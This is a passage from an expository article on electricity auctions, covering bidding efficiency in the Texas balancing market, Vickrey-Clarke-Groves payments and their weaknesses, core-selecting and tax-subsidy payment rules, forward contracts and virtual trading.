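| Calpine | 408 | 2,214 | 37% |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | 396 | 2,380 | 6% |
| Central Power and Light | 352 | 2,407 | 8% |
| City of Bryan | 56 | 488 | 45% |

Hortaçsu and Puller conclude that firms with large stakes bid close to the theoretical optimum, but on these figures only Reliant clearly did. It was also the only company to pass a separate statistical test of profit maximisation. Larger companies tended to score higher, but size explains only 15 per cent of the variation. Guadalupe's potential sales were nearly as large as Calpine's, yet it earned hardly any of the possible profit, and the small city of Bryan did better than TXU.

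The low-scoring firms mostly asked too much. In one auction, Guadalupe had a plant that could raise or lower its output at a marginal cost of $28. It offered no increase until the price reached $33 and no reduction until the price fell to $11. It therefore took no part in the auction at most of the likely prices, although its market power justified only a small markup.

The cost of trading explains these bids better than a lack of information does. Companies could see the combined bids of all sellers two days later, and choosing the best reply to rivals' bids from three days earlier would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 for the best possible bids. But one market participant estimated that even a simple trading operation would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year ($114 an hour) to run. For a company that could gain only a few hundred dollars an hour,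 careful bidding may not have been worth the cost. The companies' performance improved by about 10 percentage points a year.

### How much each group wasted

Meeting demand in the balancing market cost an average of $29,874 an hour. It would have cost $23,571 if every company had bid its marginal cost. The waste was $6,303 an hour, or 27 per cent of the minimum cost. All of it was misallocation, because demand in this market did not respond to price.

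To divide up the loss, Hortaçsu and Puller classed the six companies with the highest scores, including Reliant, TXU and Calpine, as strategic. If these six had bid at cost and the rest had bid as they did, the hourly cost would have fallen by $1,203, or 19 per cent of the loss. They attribute the other 81 per cent to the remaining companies, whose steep bids kept cheap plants out of the market.

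In the theory, output moves from large firms to smaller ones with higher costs, but in Texas much of the misallocation ran from small firms to large ones, as small companies' cheap plants stood idle. Those companies overstated their costs by far more than was in their own interest.

The 81 per cent figure is rough because only 62 of 220 auctions had complete enough data, and these were mostly from the market's first six months, when companies had had little time to learn. The division also depends on which companies count as strategic. TXU and Calpine achieved less than 40 per cent of their possible gain, so some of the waste attributed to market power was probably poor bidding. Conversely, the small companies' steep bids made it easier for large ones to raise the price, and some of the small companies' own markup was profitable. The total waste of 27 per cent applies only to the balancing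 market, not to the much larger amount of electricity that companies scheduled the day before.

### Better traders and mergers

In their 2019 study, Hortaçsu and colleagues estimate how much less production would have cost if the weaker companies had bid more skilfully. The study covers 99 auctions between August 2002 and January 2003, in the market's second year. It uses the cognitive hierarchy model, which economists developed to explain why people in laboratory games often fail to play the Nash equilibrium. A level-0 company ignores the market and produces only what it has already sold. A level-1 company assumes that all its rivals are at level 0 and bids as well as it can against them. A level-2 company assumes that its rivals are a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on.

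A company at level 1 expects its rivals not to sell more when the price rises, so it sees little risk in a large markup. Companies at higher levels expect more competition and bid closer to cost. More skilful bidding therefore makes this market more competitive, whereas in the usual theory a firm that exploits its market power better does more damage.

The smallest of the 12 companies has an estimated chance of about 50 per cent of being at level 0 and 35 per cent of being at level 1. Larger companies tend to be at higher levels, as do companies whose trading managers had degrees in economics, business or finance. The researchers identified the managers partly from LinkedIn, so the result about degrees is only suggestive.

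A nuclear plant's two-month outage provided a test. The loss of about 2,300 megawatts made it easier for the remaining companies to raise the price, so a strategic company should have submitted a steeper curve. The three largest companies did, and the three smallest did not. When Hortaçsu and colleagues estimated the model without data from the outage, it explained 56 per cent of the variation in companies' profits during the outage. A model in which every company replies perfectly to its rivals' bids explained 25 per cent. (The comparison is somewhat generous to the hierarchy model, because the researchers chose its description of level 0 to match the steep bids in the data.)

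They then simulated what would happen if some companies became as skilful as larger ones:

| Change | Production cost when extra output is needed | Production cost when less output is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Six smallest companies bid like the median-sized one | −7.0% | −18.4% |
| Three smallest bid like the median-sized one | −4.7% | −14.2% |
| All above the median bid like the largest | −2.7% | −13.4% |

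Most of the saving comes from the smallest companies, even though they have little capacity. It comes almost entirely from their own bids, since the saving in the first column is still 6.2 per cent when rivals don't notice that the six smallest companies have improved.

Mergers can lower production costs for the same reason. If the largest company took over the smallest one's bidding, concentration would rise but production costs would fall, because cheap plants that had been idle would start to run. When a medium-sized company merges with a large one, the extra market power raises costs by more than the better bidding lowers them. The simulations change only who writes the bids, leaving plants, contracts and day-ahead schedules as they were. A small company could achieve the same improvement without a merger by paying someone else to bid for it.

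Competition did not quickly remove the weaker bidders. They offered essentially the same amount of capacity in the second year as in the first, and only one of the companies studied had changed owners by 2005.

### Bidding with known costs

In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns the costs, so nobody has to estimate them. In *An Experiment on Supply Function Competition*, Bolle, Grimm and colleagues (2013) found that supply function equilibrium described subjects' bids fairly well. But markets with three identical sellers produced less than the equilibrium predicts, which suggests tacit collusion like that suspected in Britain. Subjects also changed their bids when the probabilities of different demand levels changed, although in theory those probabilities should not matter.

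Brandts, Reynolds and Schram (2014), in *Pivotal Suppliers and Market Power in Experimental Supply Function Competition*, varied the amount of capacity and how it was divided among sellers. Pivotal sellers used their power to raise prices. Bids fell within the wide range of supply function equilibria, but they did not fit the equilibrium selected by either of two refinements of the theory. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that pivotal sellers have an incentive to raise prices than it is for any precise prediction of the price.

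In the Valencia experiment on private information, sellers charged less than predicted, but waste was greater than predicted because their bids varied so much. Similarly, differences in bidding skill caused more waste in Texas than market power did. Students can bid badly for lack of practice, but the Texas companies had been bidding every hour for a year by the time the second study began. Hortaçsu and Puller note that bidders in many laboratory auctions seem to learn faster than those companies did, if one round counts as one day.

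### Measuring markups today

The estimates for Britain, California and Texas date from 1992 to 2003 and are a poor guide to current markups. The British index fell significantly in October and November 2000, according to Evans and Green, cited by Sweeting, and new trading rules replaced the auction in March 2001.

Recent swings in fuel prices have made the cost comparison harder. Sánchez Canales, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical estimate of the electricity supply curve from market outcomes*, looked for periods between 2019 and 2024 in which the relation between price and quantity in Germany stayed stable. These periods were often long, but the relation shifted repeatedly during the energy crisis, mainly because of fuel prices. If gas costs €100 per megawatt-hour of energy, a plant with an efficiency of 50 per cent spends €200 on fuel for each megawatt-hour of electricity. An analyst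 who underestimated the gas price by 10 per cent would calculate a markup of €20 even if the plant had bid at cost.

Sánchez Canales and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting supply curves to market prices and quantities, without any data on plants' costs. Such a curve is useful for predicting how the price would respond to a change in demand. But it includes any markups the firms added, so measuring those markups still requires a separate estimate of cost.

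Two other recent studies, Xu and Stiewe's of idle German plants and Eschenbaum's of battery-bidding software in Australia, measure narrower effects. Neither estimates the average markup or the deadweight loss in its market.

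## Payments that make honest cost reports the best choice

Careful bidding was probably not worth the cost for the small Texas companies. They would not have needed to bid carefully if the auction's payments had made each company's true cost curve its best bid. Vickrey (1961) described such payments in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*.

Vickrey imagined a public agency that buys everything the sellers produce and resells it to the buyers. If the agency knew the competitive price, it could announce that price, and no seller could change it. But the agency would have to work out the price from the sellers' reports, so sellers would still gain by overstating their costs. Vickrey therefore proposed changing what each seller receives for each unit.

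### A different price for every unit

The operator adds up the supply functions and sets outputs as before. It then pays each firm, for its rth unit, the price that would have cleared the market if that firm had supplied only r units and every other firm's supply function had stayed the same.

In the three-firm market, firms 2 and 3 together offer p units at a price of p. If firm 1 supplied only r units, the other two would supply the remaining 100 − r, and the price would be 100 − r. Firm 1 is paid this price for its rth unit, so it receives 99 for its 1st unit, 75 for its 25th and 50 for its 50th. The average is 75, which gives a total of 3,750 for its 50 units. Firm 2's rivals offer 1.5p units, so the price for its rth unit is (100 − r)/1.5. This falls from about 67 to 50 over its 25 units, for a total of 1,458.

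Suppose firm 1 submits p/2 instead of its true curve, as in the earlier example. It then sells 33⅓ units instead of 50. The units it no longer sells would have earned prices falling from 66⅔ to 50, at costs rising from 33⅓ to 50, so its profit drops from 2,500 to 2,222. Under a uniform price, the same misreport raised its profit by a third. Here the misreport doesn't change what the firm receives for the first 33⅓ units, so it gains nothing on them.

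Understating costs doesn't help either. If firm 1 submits 2p, it sells an extra 16⅔ units at prices between 50 and 33⅓, but each costs firm 1 between 50 and 66⅔ to produce. Its profit again falls to 2,222. Each misreport lowers firm 1's profit by 278, exactly the amount it wastes in resources.

### Why truth is best whatever the others report

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended Vickrey's idea to other problems in the early 1970s, so economists call the result the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment. It equals the cost that a firm's presence saves the rest of the market:

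payment to firm i = J₋ᵢ − K₋ᵢ.

J₋ᵢ is the lowest cost at which the other firms could meet demand without firm i, and K₋ᵢ is what the other firms' actual outputs cost them. Both figures come from the other firms' reports. Subtracting firm i's true cost gives its profit:

profit of firm i = J₋ᵢ − (K₋ᵢ + firm i's true cost).

Firm i's report has no effect on J₋ᵢ, so the firm wants the expression in brackets to be as small as possible. The operator chooses outputs to minimise K₋ᵢ plus firm i's reported cost. If the report is true, the operator minimises the same expression that the firm wants minimised, and no other report can lead to a smaller value. This holds whether or not the other reports are honest, so a firm doesn't need to predict its rivals' bids, although it does need to know its own costs.

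| | Rivals' cost without the firm | Rivals' cost with the firm | VCG payment | Payment per unit | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 5,000 | 1,250 | 3,750 | 75 | 2,500 |
| Firm 2 | 3,333 | 1,875 | 1,458 | 58.3 | 833 |
| Firm 3 | 3,333 | 1,875 | 1,458 | 58.3 | 833 |
| Total | | | 6,667 | | 4,167 |

An operator that wants truthful reports has very little freedom to choose payments other than VCG's. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom (2006) give a version of a theorem by Bengt Holmström, which shows that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only rule that makes truth the best report whatever others do, always produces the efficient outcome, and pays nothing to firms that sell nothing. Yet large auctions of many units or items hardly ever use it.

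### What the operator has to pay

In the three-firm market, VCG payments remove the waste of 120 that strategic linear bids cause and cut the total paid to firms from 10,856 to 6,667, which is still a third more than the 5,000 that price takers would receive. With the one-number bids D − w/p, buyers would pay about 6,800 and the waste would be only 13, so this simpler rule does almost as well as VCG.

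Johari and Tsitsiklis object that VCG payments have no upper limit. Suppose firms 2 and 3 could make only 40 units each, and each unit of unmet demand cost buyers 1,000. Without firm 1, 20 units of demand would go unmet, so firm 1's payment would be 3,200 + 20,000 − 1,250 = 21,950. But with a pivotal supplier like firm 1, buyers would pay more under a uniform price, because firm 1 could cut its output to 20 units and raise the price to 1,000 on all 100 units.

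Buyers can also pay less under a uniform price than under VCG. Suppose demand is 100 units and a large producer can meet all of it at no cost. Its rivals could make 60 units at a cost of 1 each, 20 at 2 each and 20 at 4 each. If the rivals bid at cost, the large producer does best by asking just under 1 and selling all 100 units, so buyers pay about 100. Under VCG it receives what its rivals would have spent to replace its output, which is 60 + 40 + 80 = 180. The outcome is efficient either way. Buyers pay less under the uniform price because the producer has to sell every unit at the same price and would lose too many sales by raising it.

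Caragiannis, Jiang and Skoulakis (2025) prove in *Rethinking Pricing in Energy Markets* that, for some markets with n producers, the average VCG price exceeds the price in the worst uniform-price equilibrium by a factor that grows in proportion to log n.

Ausubel and Milgrom also defend the high payments. When firms' costs are private and independent of each other, a rule must pay the same on average as VCG if it always gives the efficient outcome and pays nothing to firms that sell nothing. An operator that wants to pay less on average therefore has to accept some waste. The uniform price in the last example was cheap and efficient, but it would be inefficient for some other costs the firms might have.

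### Deficits when buyers respond to the price

If demand is fixed, the operator can exactly cover its payments to the firms in the three-firm market by charging buyers 66⅔ per unit. If demand responds to price, a charge above the competitive price makes buyers consume too little, which is one of the losses the payments are supposed to prevent.

In the equal-firms market, buyers take the efficient 50 units only at a price of 50, so they pay 2,500. With two firms, VCG payments total 2,917, so the operator has to cover the other 417 from another source. For N firms, the shortfall is 1,250/(2N − 1).

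| Equal firms | Deadweight loss that VCG removes | Subsidy it needs | Loss removed per dollar of subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 278 | 1,250 | $0.22 |
| 2 | 60 | 417 | $0.14 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 139 | $0.05 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 66 | $0.03 |

The subsidy falls more slowly than the loss as the number of firms grows, and all of it goes to the firms. Two firms together earn 1,667 under VCG, compared with 1,547 in the supply function equilibrium and 1,250 in competitive equilibrium. If taxpayers fund the subsidy, the public is 417 worse off than under perfect competition, while strategic bidding leaves buyers 357 worse off.

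Vickrey called the shortfall the basic drawback of his scheme. Covering it with taxes has administrative costs and distorts other markets, and he thought it highly doubtful that the full scheme could be justified. With two equal firms, the scheme is worthwhile only if raising a dollar of tax wastes less than 14 cents. He looked for cheaper versions, but each one either required outside information about the competitive price or gave firms a reason to misreport again.

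An electricity operator can also recover the money through a fixed monthly charge on each customer. This charge affects how much electricity people use only if it makes them disconnect, and few would. The total bill would still be higher than under strategic bidding in the equal-firms market.

The problem is worse when large buyers also bid strategically, because they too need payments to report honestly. In *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets*, Karaca and Kamgarpour (2018) cite a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that no rule for such two-sided markets can always be efficient, make honest reporting the best choice, balance the budget and leave every participant willing to take part. In their example of a small network with buyers and sellers, the operator ends up $34.80 short under VCG payments.

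*Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) shows that the subsidy needed to cover the VCG deficit never exceeds the total gains from trade (the welfare created by the efficient trades). A subsidy capped at any smaller share of those gains cannot guarantee full efficiency in every market. With two equal firms and price-taking buyers, the deficit is only 17 per cent of maximum welfare.

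### Unequal prices and mergers

Under VCG, firm 1 receives 75 per unit and the other two receive 58.3, although all three sell the same electricity. Johari and Tsitsiklis call this an implicit unfairness, and Karaca and Kamgarpour note that the law might not allow prices that depend on the seller. One reply is that every firm receives the same 50 for its last unit, and firm 1's average is higher because the market would have to spend more per unit to replace its output than to replace either of the others'.

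The higher average also gives firms a reason to merge. If firms 2 and 3 merged, the market would have to replace 50 units without the merged firm, instead of 25 without either firm alone. The merged firm would be paid 3,750, while the two separate firms receive 2,917 in total. The merger would cost buyers another 833 without changing any plant's output. Under a uniform price, the owners would also gain from merging, but the merger could increase waste as well as what buyers pay.

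### Collusion and false names

No firm in the three-firm market can gain by making a false report alone, but two can gain by doing so together. If firms 2 and 3 both report a marginal cost of 3q instead of 2q, each sells 20 units instead of 25, and each makes the other look harder to replace. Their profits rise from 833 to 950 each, and the waste is 100.

Firms can even raise each other's payments without any waste. Vickrey pointed out that if they all have a good idea of what the price will be, each can report its costs honestly near that price and exaggerate them at higher prices. Each firm's exaggeration leaves outputs and its own payment unchanged but raises the other firms' payments.

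Start-up costs allow a more damaging kind of collusion. Suppose the operator needs 100 units and has three plants:

- Plant A can make all 100 units. It costs 1,000 to start and nothing to run.
- Plants B and C can make 50 units each, at a total cost of 800 each.

Honest bids lead the operator to choose A, which is efficient. But if B and C both bid zero, the operator picks them instead. Without B, it would have to start A for 1,000, so it pays B 1,000, and it pays C 1,000 for the same reason. Each makes a profit of 200, and production costs 1,600 instead of 1,000. If one company owned both plants, it could do the same by registering them under two names. With a single bid of zero for all 100 units, it would receive only 1,000 and lose 600.

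The trick works because B is useful only when C is also available. Ausubel and Milgrom show that VCG is safe from collusion by losing bidders and from bidding under false names if bidders are substitutes. In a procurement auction, this means that adding one seller never makes another more valuable. The three-firm market meets this condition. If firm 1 split into two equal halves, its total payment would fall from 3,750 to 2,917. Karaca, Sessa and colleagues (2017), in *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods*, find a similar sufficient condition on bids and constraints, but it does not cover start-up costs. Karaca and Kamgarpour point out that power networks also generally fail it.

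### Disclosing costs to the operator

In *Evaluation of a Truthful Revelation Auction in the Context of Energy Markets*, Hobbs, Rothkopf and colleagues (2000) designed a VCG auction for electricity and gas pipeline capacity and simulated it for markets including PJM. The auction is efficient if firms maximise profit, but they warn that it may run a deficit and that suppliers and consumers can game it by cooperating. They add that bidders have to reveal private information and that the organiser may cheat, two concerns that have also kept Vickrey auctions for single items rare.

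An honest bid contains a firm's whole cost curve, which a large customer or fuel supplier could use against it in later negotiations. But uniform pricing doesn't keep costs secret either, since economists can often work them out from strategic bids.

The operator can cheat because each firm's payment depends on what its rivals would have charged. In the three-firm market, the operator could invent a fourth seller that offers any quantity at 51. This seller would sell nothing, since the market clears at 50, but no other firm would receive more than 51 for any unit. Total payments would fall from 6,667 to about 5,100. A non-profit operator has less reason to do this than a private buyer. Publishing all the bids would make the fraud easier to detect, but it would also reveal every firm's costs to its rivals.

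### Core-selecting payments

Karaca and Kamgarpour propose payments that resist collusion by losing bidders and bidding under false names, but weaken the incentive to report costs truthfully. The payments must lie in the core, which means that no group consisting of the operator and some of the firms could all do better by trading among themselves, judging by the submitted bids.

In the example with start-up costs, the operator could buy from plant A for 1,000, so core payments to B and C can total no more than 1,000. B and C spend 1,600, so bidding zero is no longer profitable.

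Core payments have a drawback when B and C really are the cheaper plants. Suppose each costs 400. VCG would pay them 600 each, or 1,200 in total, but core payments again cannot exceed 1,000 in total, so each might receive 500. Plant B could then gain by reporting a cost of 599. The operator would still choose it, since 599 + 400 is less than 1,000, and B's profit would rise from 100 to about 199. If C did the same, their bids would total 1,198. The operator would start A instead, wasting 200 because B and C's true costs total only 800.

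Karaca and Kamgarpour prove that a firm acting alone can gain no more from misreporting its costs than its VCG profit minus its profit under the core payments. They choose the core payments that give firms the largest total profit, which minimises the sum of these gains. When the VCG payments are in the core, as in the three-firm market, this rule selects them.

Uniform prices, and the separate prices for each location that many grids use, also lie in the core when they support the efficient outcome. Existing auctions already have this protection in simple markets. The new payments offer more where start-up costs or network constraints mean that no such prices exist. They also never leave the operator of a two-sided market with a deficit. In the small network where VCG left a $34.80 deficit, they broke even.

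Karaca and Kamgarpour also applied the rules to bids from a real auction, in which Switzerland's grid operator bought reserve power for a week in November 2014. The operator paid the winning sellers their bids, 2.293 million Swiss francs in total. For the same bids, core-selecting payments would have been 2.437 million and VCG payments 2.529 million. Calculating either set took about ten minutes. These totals do not show which rule would cost least in practice, because sellers who are paid what they bid have a reason to mark up their bids, and would have bid differently under the other two rules.

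### A tax and subsidy on top of one price

An auction can be efficient even if suppliers don't report their true costs, as long as its equilibrium leads to the right outputs. *Capacity Games with Supply Function Competition* (Anderson, Chen and Shao, 2019) studies suppliers who know each other's costs and are paid what they bid. If adding a supplier never makes another more valuable, there are equilibria in which each supplier bids its costs plus the profit it would earn in a VCG auction, and the buyer makes the efficient choice.

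Lin and colleagues also aim for an efficient equilibrium, but they keep one market price. Each firm submits a linear bid qᵢ = bᵢp. Besides its revenue at the market price, it receives

qᵢ² / (2B₋ᵢ) − φd² / (2B₋ᵢ),

where d is demand, B₋ᵢ is the sum of the rivals' bids, and φ is a constant that the operator sets in advance. The total can be a subsidy or a tax.

To see what a firm will do, write its income in terms of its output. The rivals supply the other d − qᵢ units, so the price is (d − qᵢ)/B₋ᵢ. Market revenue plus the first term of the extra payment comes to

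qᵢ(d − qᵢ)/B₋ᵢ + qᵢ²/(2B₋ᵢ) = (dqᵢ − qᵢ²/2) / B₋ᵢ.

One more unit of output increases the firm's payment by (d − qᵢ)/B₋ᵢ, which is the market price. The φ term depends only on the rivals' bids, so it does not affect the firm's choice. The firm therefore expands until its marginal cost equals the price, as a price taker would. When every active firm does this and supply equals demand, total cost is at its minimum.

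The first term of the extra payment exactly offsets what a firm normally loses when its extra output lowers the price.

The proof requires that at least two firms produce in the efficient outcome. If only one did, its rivals would bid zero, and that firm could raise the price without limit by offering less and less.

### The same payments as VCG

With φ = 0, these are VCG payments. A linear bid bᵢ amounts to reporting a cost of qᵢ²/(2bᵢ). According to the bids, firm i's rivals could meet all of demand at a cost of d²/(2B₋ᵢ), and producing their actual output, d − qᵢ, costs them (d − qᵢ)²/(2B₋ᵢ). The VCG payment to firm i is the difference, (dqᵢ − qᵢ²/2)/B₋ᵢ, which is the same income as above.

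In the three-firm market, the bids are 1, ½ and ½. Firm 1 receives 2,500 at the market price and a subsidy of 1,250, for a total of 3,750. Firms 2 and 3 each receive 1,250 at the market price and a subsidy of 208, for a total of 1,458. The subsidies to all three firms total 1,667.

The second term recovers that money. It charges 5,000φ to firm 1 and 3,333φ to each of the other two, for a total of 11,667φ, so the budget balances when φ = 1/7.

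| Total received by | Price takers | Strategic linear bids | φ = 0 (VCG) | φ = 1/7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 2,500 | 4,238 | 3,750 | 3,036 |
| Firm 2 | 1,250 | 3,309 | 1,458 | 982 |
| Firm 3 | 1,250 | 3,309 | 1,458 | 982 |
| All firms | 5,000 | 10,856 | 6,667 | 5,000 |

With φ = 1/7, output is efficient and buyers pay only the competitive price. Firms 2 and 3 each pay a tax of 268, and firm 1 receives the combined 536 as a subsidy. All three firms still make a profit.

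In this market, a firm's true cost curve is its best linear bid whatever its rivals bid, because its marginal cost is a straight line through the origin. When one number cannot describe the whole cost curve, the best bid matches marginal cost at the price the firm expects, so it depends on what rivals will do. Johari and Tsitsiklis had proposed one-number bids with VCG-style payments in *Efficiency of Scalar-Parameterized Mechanisms* (2009), where efficiency also depends on reaching an equilibrium. *Almost Budget Balanced Mechanisms with Scalar Bids* (2016) combines such bids with payments that nearly balance the budget when buyers compete for a fixed supply.

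### Why the operator needs to know the costs

The value of φ that balances the budget is

φ = [ sum of qᵢ²/(d − qᵢ) ] / [ d² × sum of 1/(d − qᵢ) ],

where the q's are the efficient outputs. The operator does not know these before the auction, because they depend on the firms' true costs. If the three firms had equal costs, φ would have to be 1/9. If firm 1's efficient share were 75 per cent and the others split the rest, it would have to be 0.36. An operator that wrongly assumed equal costs in the original market would end up 370 short.

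The operator could calculate φ from the bids, but then a firm could change its tax by changing its bid, and the proof would fail. Lin and colleagues suggest learning φ over time, but leave the method as an open problem. In the three-firm market, the same φ would work at every level of demand, since the efficient shares never change. But firms that expected today's bids to affect tomorrow's φ would again have a reason to misreport. Vickrey found the same difficulty in 1961, when every cheaper version of his scheme either needed outside information or gave participants a reason to misreport.

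Balancing the budget can also drive firms out of the market. In Lin and colleagues' numerical test, three firms supply 10,000 megawatts, and firm 1's efficient share is 71 per cent. Their rule lowers production cost from $152,628 to $135,714 and the price from $43.30 to $17.10. But the budget balances at φ = 0.31, where the formula gives each of the two smaller firms a loss of about $24,000. Those firms would do better to stay out, but the proof assumes that they take part. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the tax may discourage participation and suggest a smaller φ, with outside money covering the difference.

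Their model also leaves out capacity limits, transmission lines and demand that responds to price.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Several recent proposals apply these payments to information that today's auctions don't collect. Singhal, Mitridati and Romao (2026), in *Truthful Production Uncertainty in Electricity Markets*, propose that wind and solar producers report how uncertain their output is. The operator has to buy more reserves when a producer's output is more uncertain. If the operator took these extra reserves into account without changing the payments, a producer with uncertain output would gain by claiming to be more predictable.

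Under one such rule, producers report their possible outputs and the probability of each the day before, then report their actual output on the day. At each stage, the payment reflects how much the producer lowers the system's costs. In a simulation, five producers each expect to make 20 megawatt-hours, but one has a standard deviation of 32. The operator leaves that producer out and buys 19 megawatt-hours of reliable power instead, at an average system cost of €416. If the operator had to guess a single level of uncertainty for all five producers, the cost would be €471 with a guess that was too low for most of them and €1,162 with a much higher one. The size of the saving therefore depends on the guess.

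In the day-ahead stage, reporting true costs is a producer's best choice only if the other producers report theirs truthfully too. Singhal and colleagues say this leaves the payment rule open to collusion. The operator also has to solve its scheduling problem again for each producer, with that producer left out.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) covers participants who can't write down their cost curves, such as households that might cut their consumption for a payment. The operator asks each participant to choose between options, estimates its costs from the answers, and calculates VCG payments from the estimates. The mechanism is only approximately truthful and efficient. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions, so asking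 four times as many questions roughly halves it.

Koumpis, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers*, use penalties instead. Participants, who both consume and produce electricity, can profit by understating their day-ahead demand and trading the difference in real time. The penalty rule uses past data to estimate honest demand and makes understating it expensive, while honest participants pay no penalty. Singhal and colleagues object that this requires mostly the same participants to stay in the market over time.

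A local trading platform can come closer to Vickrey's first idea, a price that nobody can influence. Eschenbaum and Greber (2026), in *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading*, simulate households with solar panels and batteries. Under their main pricing rule, strategic behaviour raises the cost of trading with the wider grid by about 6 per cent. Another rule, the mid-market rate, almost eliminates the incentive to withhold electricity. But it removes the reward for storing electricity just to sell it later, which is one of the main uses of a battery.

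VCG is still not a common choice for running a power market. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) favours one-number bids because they are simpler and require participants to exchange much less information, even though they lose some welfare. *The Potential Welfare Gains from Curtailment Trading Under Non-Firm Interconnection* (2026) considers a market in which electricity users trade cuts in their supply. It uses VCG only as a benchmark for truthful bidding and does not propose it as the payment rule, because VCG may run a deficit and requires recalculating the market once for every participant.

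## Forward contracts, splitting firms and paying each bid

Generators usually sell much of their output before the auction at a fixed price. In Britain they did this mainly through contracts for differences. Suppose such a contract covers 10 units at a price of 55. If the auction price is 60, the generator pays the buyer the difference of 5 per unit. If the auction price is 50, the buyer pays the generator 5 per unit. The generator ends up with 55 per unit either way, so it gains nothing on those 10 units from a higher auction price.

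The markup formula therefore leaves out the f units that a firm has sold in advance:

markup = (q − f) / (sum of rivals' Sⱼ′ − D′).

Anderson and Hu, in *Strategic retailer behaviour in an electricity contract market*, prove that contracts shift straight supply curves without changing their slopes. For two firms in the equal-firms market, the denominator of the markup therefore stays at 1.366. Without contracts, the markup is 21.1/1.366, or 15.5. If each firm has sold half its output in advance, the markup falls to 8.4, the price from 57.7 to 54.2, and the deadweight loss from 59.8 to 17.6. With 80 per cent sold in advance, the loss is 3.1.

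Holmberg and Newbery simulate markets with five and ten firms and find that selling half of expected output in advance cuts the welfare loss by a factor of 4 to 10, about as much as doubling the number of firms. They expect a larger reduction in most real markets, where contracts cover 80 to 100 per cent of output.

A contract for a fixed quantity can also make firms produce too much. If the two firms had each sold 11.5 units in advance and demand fell to 30 − p, each would produce less than it had sold. Both would then gain from a lower price, so they would bid below cost. The price would be 13.8 instead of the competitive 15. The welfare loss would be 1.5, which is still less than the 5.4 lost without contracts.

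### Why firms would sell in advance

When the two firms sell half their output in advance at the expected auction price, each firm's profit falls from 774 to 717. Some firms sell in advance anyway because they dislike risk or because a regulator requires it. Others may want to keep auction prices low enough to discourage new companies from building plants.

Allaz and Vila suggested a strategic reason for selling contracts in 1993. In their model, as Holmberg and Newbery describe it, firms sell contracts first and then compete by choosing quantities, as in the Cournot model. The table compares this model with supply-function competition for the two equal firms. The contract price equals the auction price, so the contracts themselves make no profit or loss.

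| Who sells 5 units in advance | Firm 1's profit, Cournot | Firm 2's profit, Cournot | Firm 1's profit, supply functions | Firm 2's profit, supply functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 800 | 800 | 774 | 774 |
| Firm 1 only | 804 | 774 | 772 | 753 |
| Both | 777 | 777 | 751 | 751 |

In the Cournot columns, selling in advance commits firm 1 to producing more, and firm 2 responds by producing less. Firm 2 can recover part of its loss by selling in advance too. Each firm therefore sells in advance regardless of what the other does. Both end up worse off than if neither had, and the deadweight loss falls from 100 to 64. If firms could see each other's contracts and kept adding new ones, the market would eventually become perfectly competitive.

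With linear supply functions, selling in advance doesn't raise a firm's profit. When firm 1 signs a contract, firm 2's supply curve stays the same, so firm 1's residual demand doesn't change. Firm 1 had already chosen the most profitable point on that demand curve, and the contract moves it to a less profitable one. Anderson and Hu report a similar result by Richard Green. In his model, firms sign no contracts if each takes its rivals' contract quantities as given, but they contract fully if they compete on price in the contract market.

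When costs or demand are not straight lines, forward contracts can change the slope of a firm's supply curve. A firm gains if its offers become less responsive to price, because its rivals then add larger markups and lose sales. Depending on the shapes of marginal cost and residual demand, the firm may achieve this by increasing or reducing its forward sales. Holmberg and Newbery conclude that Allaz and Vila's result is not robust in electricity markets.

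Rivals also have to know about the contracts in order to respond, and Hortaçsu and Puller note that contract positions in Texas were private. There are further objections:

- Murphy and Smeers showed that firms that expect contracts to lower prices will build less capacity.
- Harvey and Hogan argued that generators that meet in the market repeatedly would learn to avoid contracts, since both earn more without them.

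Holmberg and Newbery find one strategic reason to sell forward that applies to supply functions. If one firm's forward sales replace some of its rival's, the rival has more output exposed to the auction price. The rival then adds a larger markup and loses sales to the first firm. Each firm therefore has a reason to sell forward, and the market becomes more competitive.

Anderson and Hu offer another explanation, in which a large retailer pays generators extra to sign contracts. In the equal-firms market, it could offer each firm a contract for 25 units at 55.9. Each firm would still earn 774, but the auction price would fall to 50 and output would be efficient. The retailer, whose benefit in this model includes its customers' benefit, would gain the full 60 previously lost to market power.

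A speculator couldn't profitably undercut that contract. If the retailer bought from the speculator instead, the generators would have fewer contracts, so they would raise the auction price and the speculator would lose money. But this explanation holds only if retailers are large enough to affect the auction price through their own contracts.

### Virtual trading

American day-ahead markets also admit virtual traders, who neither produce nor use electricity. A virtual trader might buy 10 units a day ahead and automatically sell them back at the real-time price. Capponi, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Trading in Multi-Settlement Electricity Markets*, study the effect of such trades in a supply-function model.

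Without virtual traders, the large buyer in the model understates its day-ahead demand to push down the price, then buys the rest in real time. Virtual traders profit by buying at the low day-ahead price, and their purchases raise that price. With many traders, the gap between the day-ahead and real-time prices disappears. The buyer then has no reason to prefer the day-ahead market and reduces its bid there even further, while virtual traders' purchases make up for the reduction.

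Capponi and colleagues compare data from before and after virtual trading began and report that the average price gap fell by 313 per cent in California and 240 per cent in New York. A gap cannot shrink by more than 100 per cent, so either the gap must have changed sign or the percentages must use the later gap as the base.

Virtual purchases might also restrain generators, because a generator's day-ahead sale to a trader is a forward sale like any other. The study doesn't test this, since its conventional supplier submits a fixed curve that everyone knows.

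### Selling plants to new owners

Competition authorities sometimes require a large generator to auction the rights to part of its output for a limited time. Holmberg and Newbery point out that this is equivalent to selling a package of forward contracts. Selling the plant itself does more, because the new owner becomes a rival that can expand output when the price rises.

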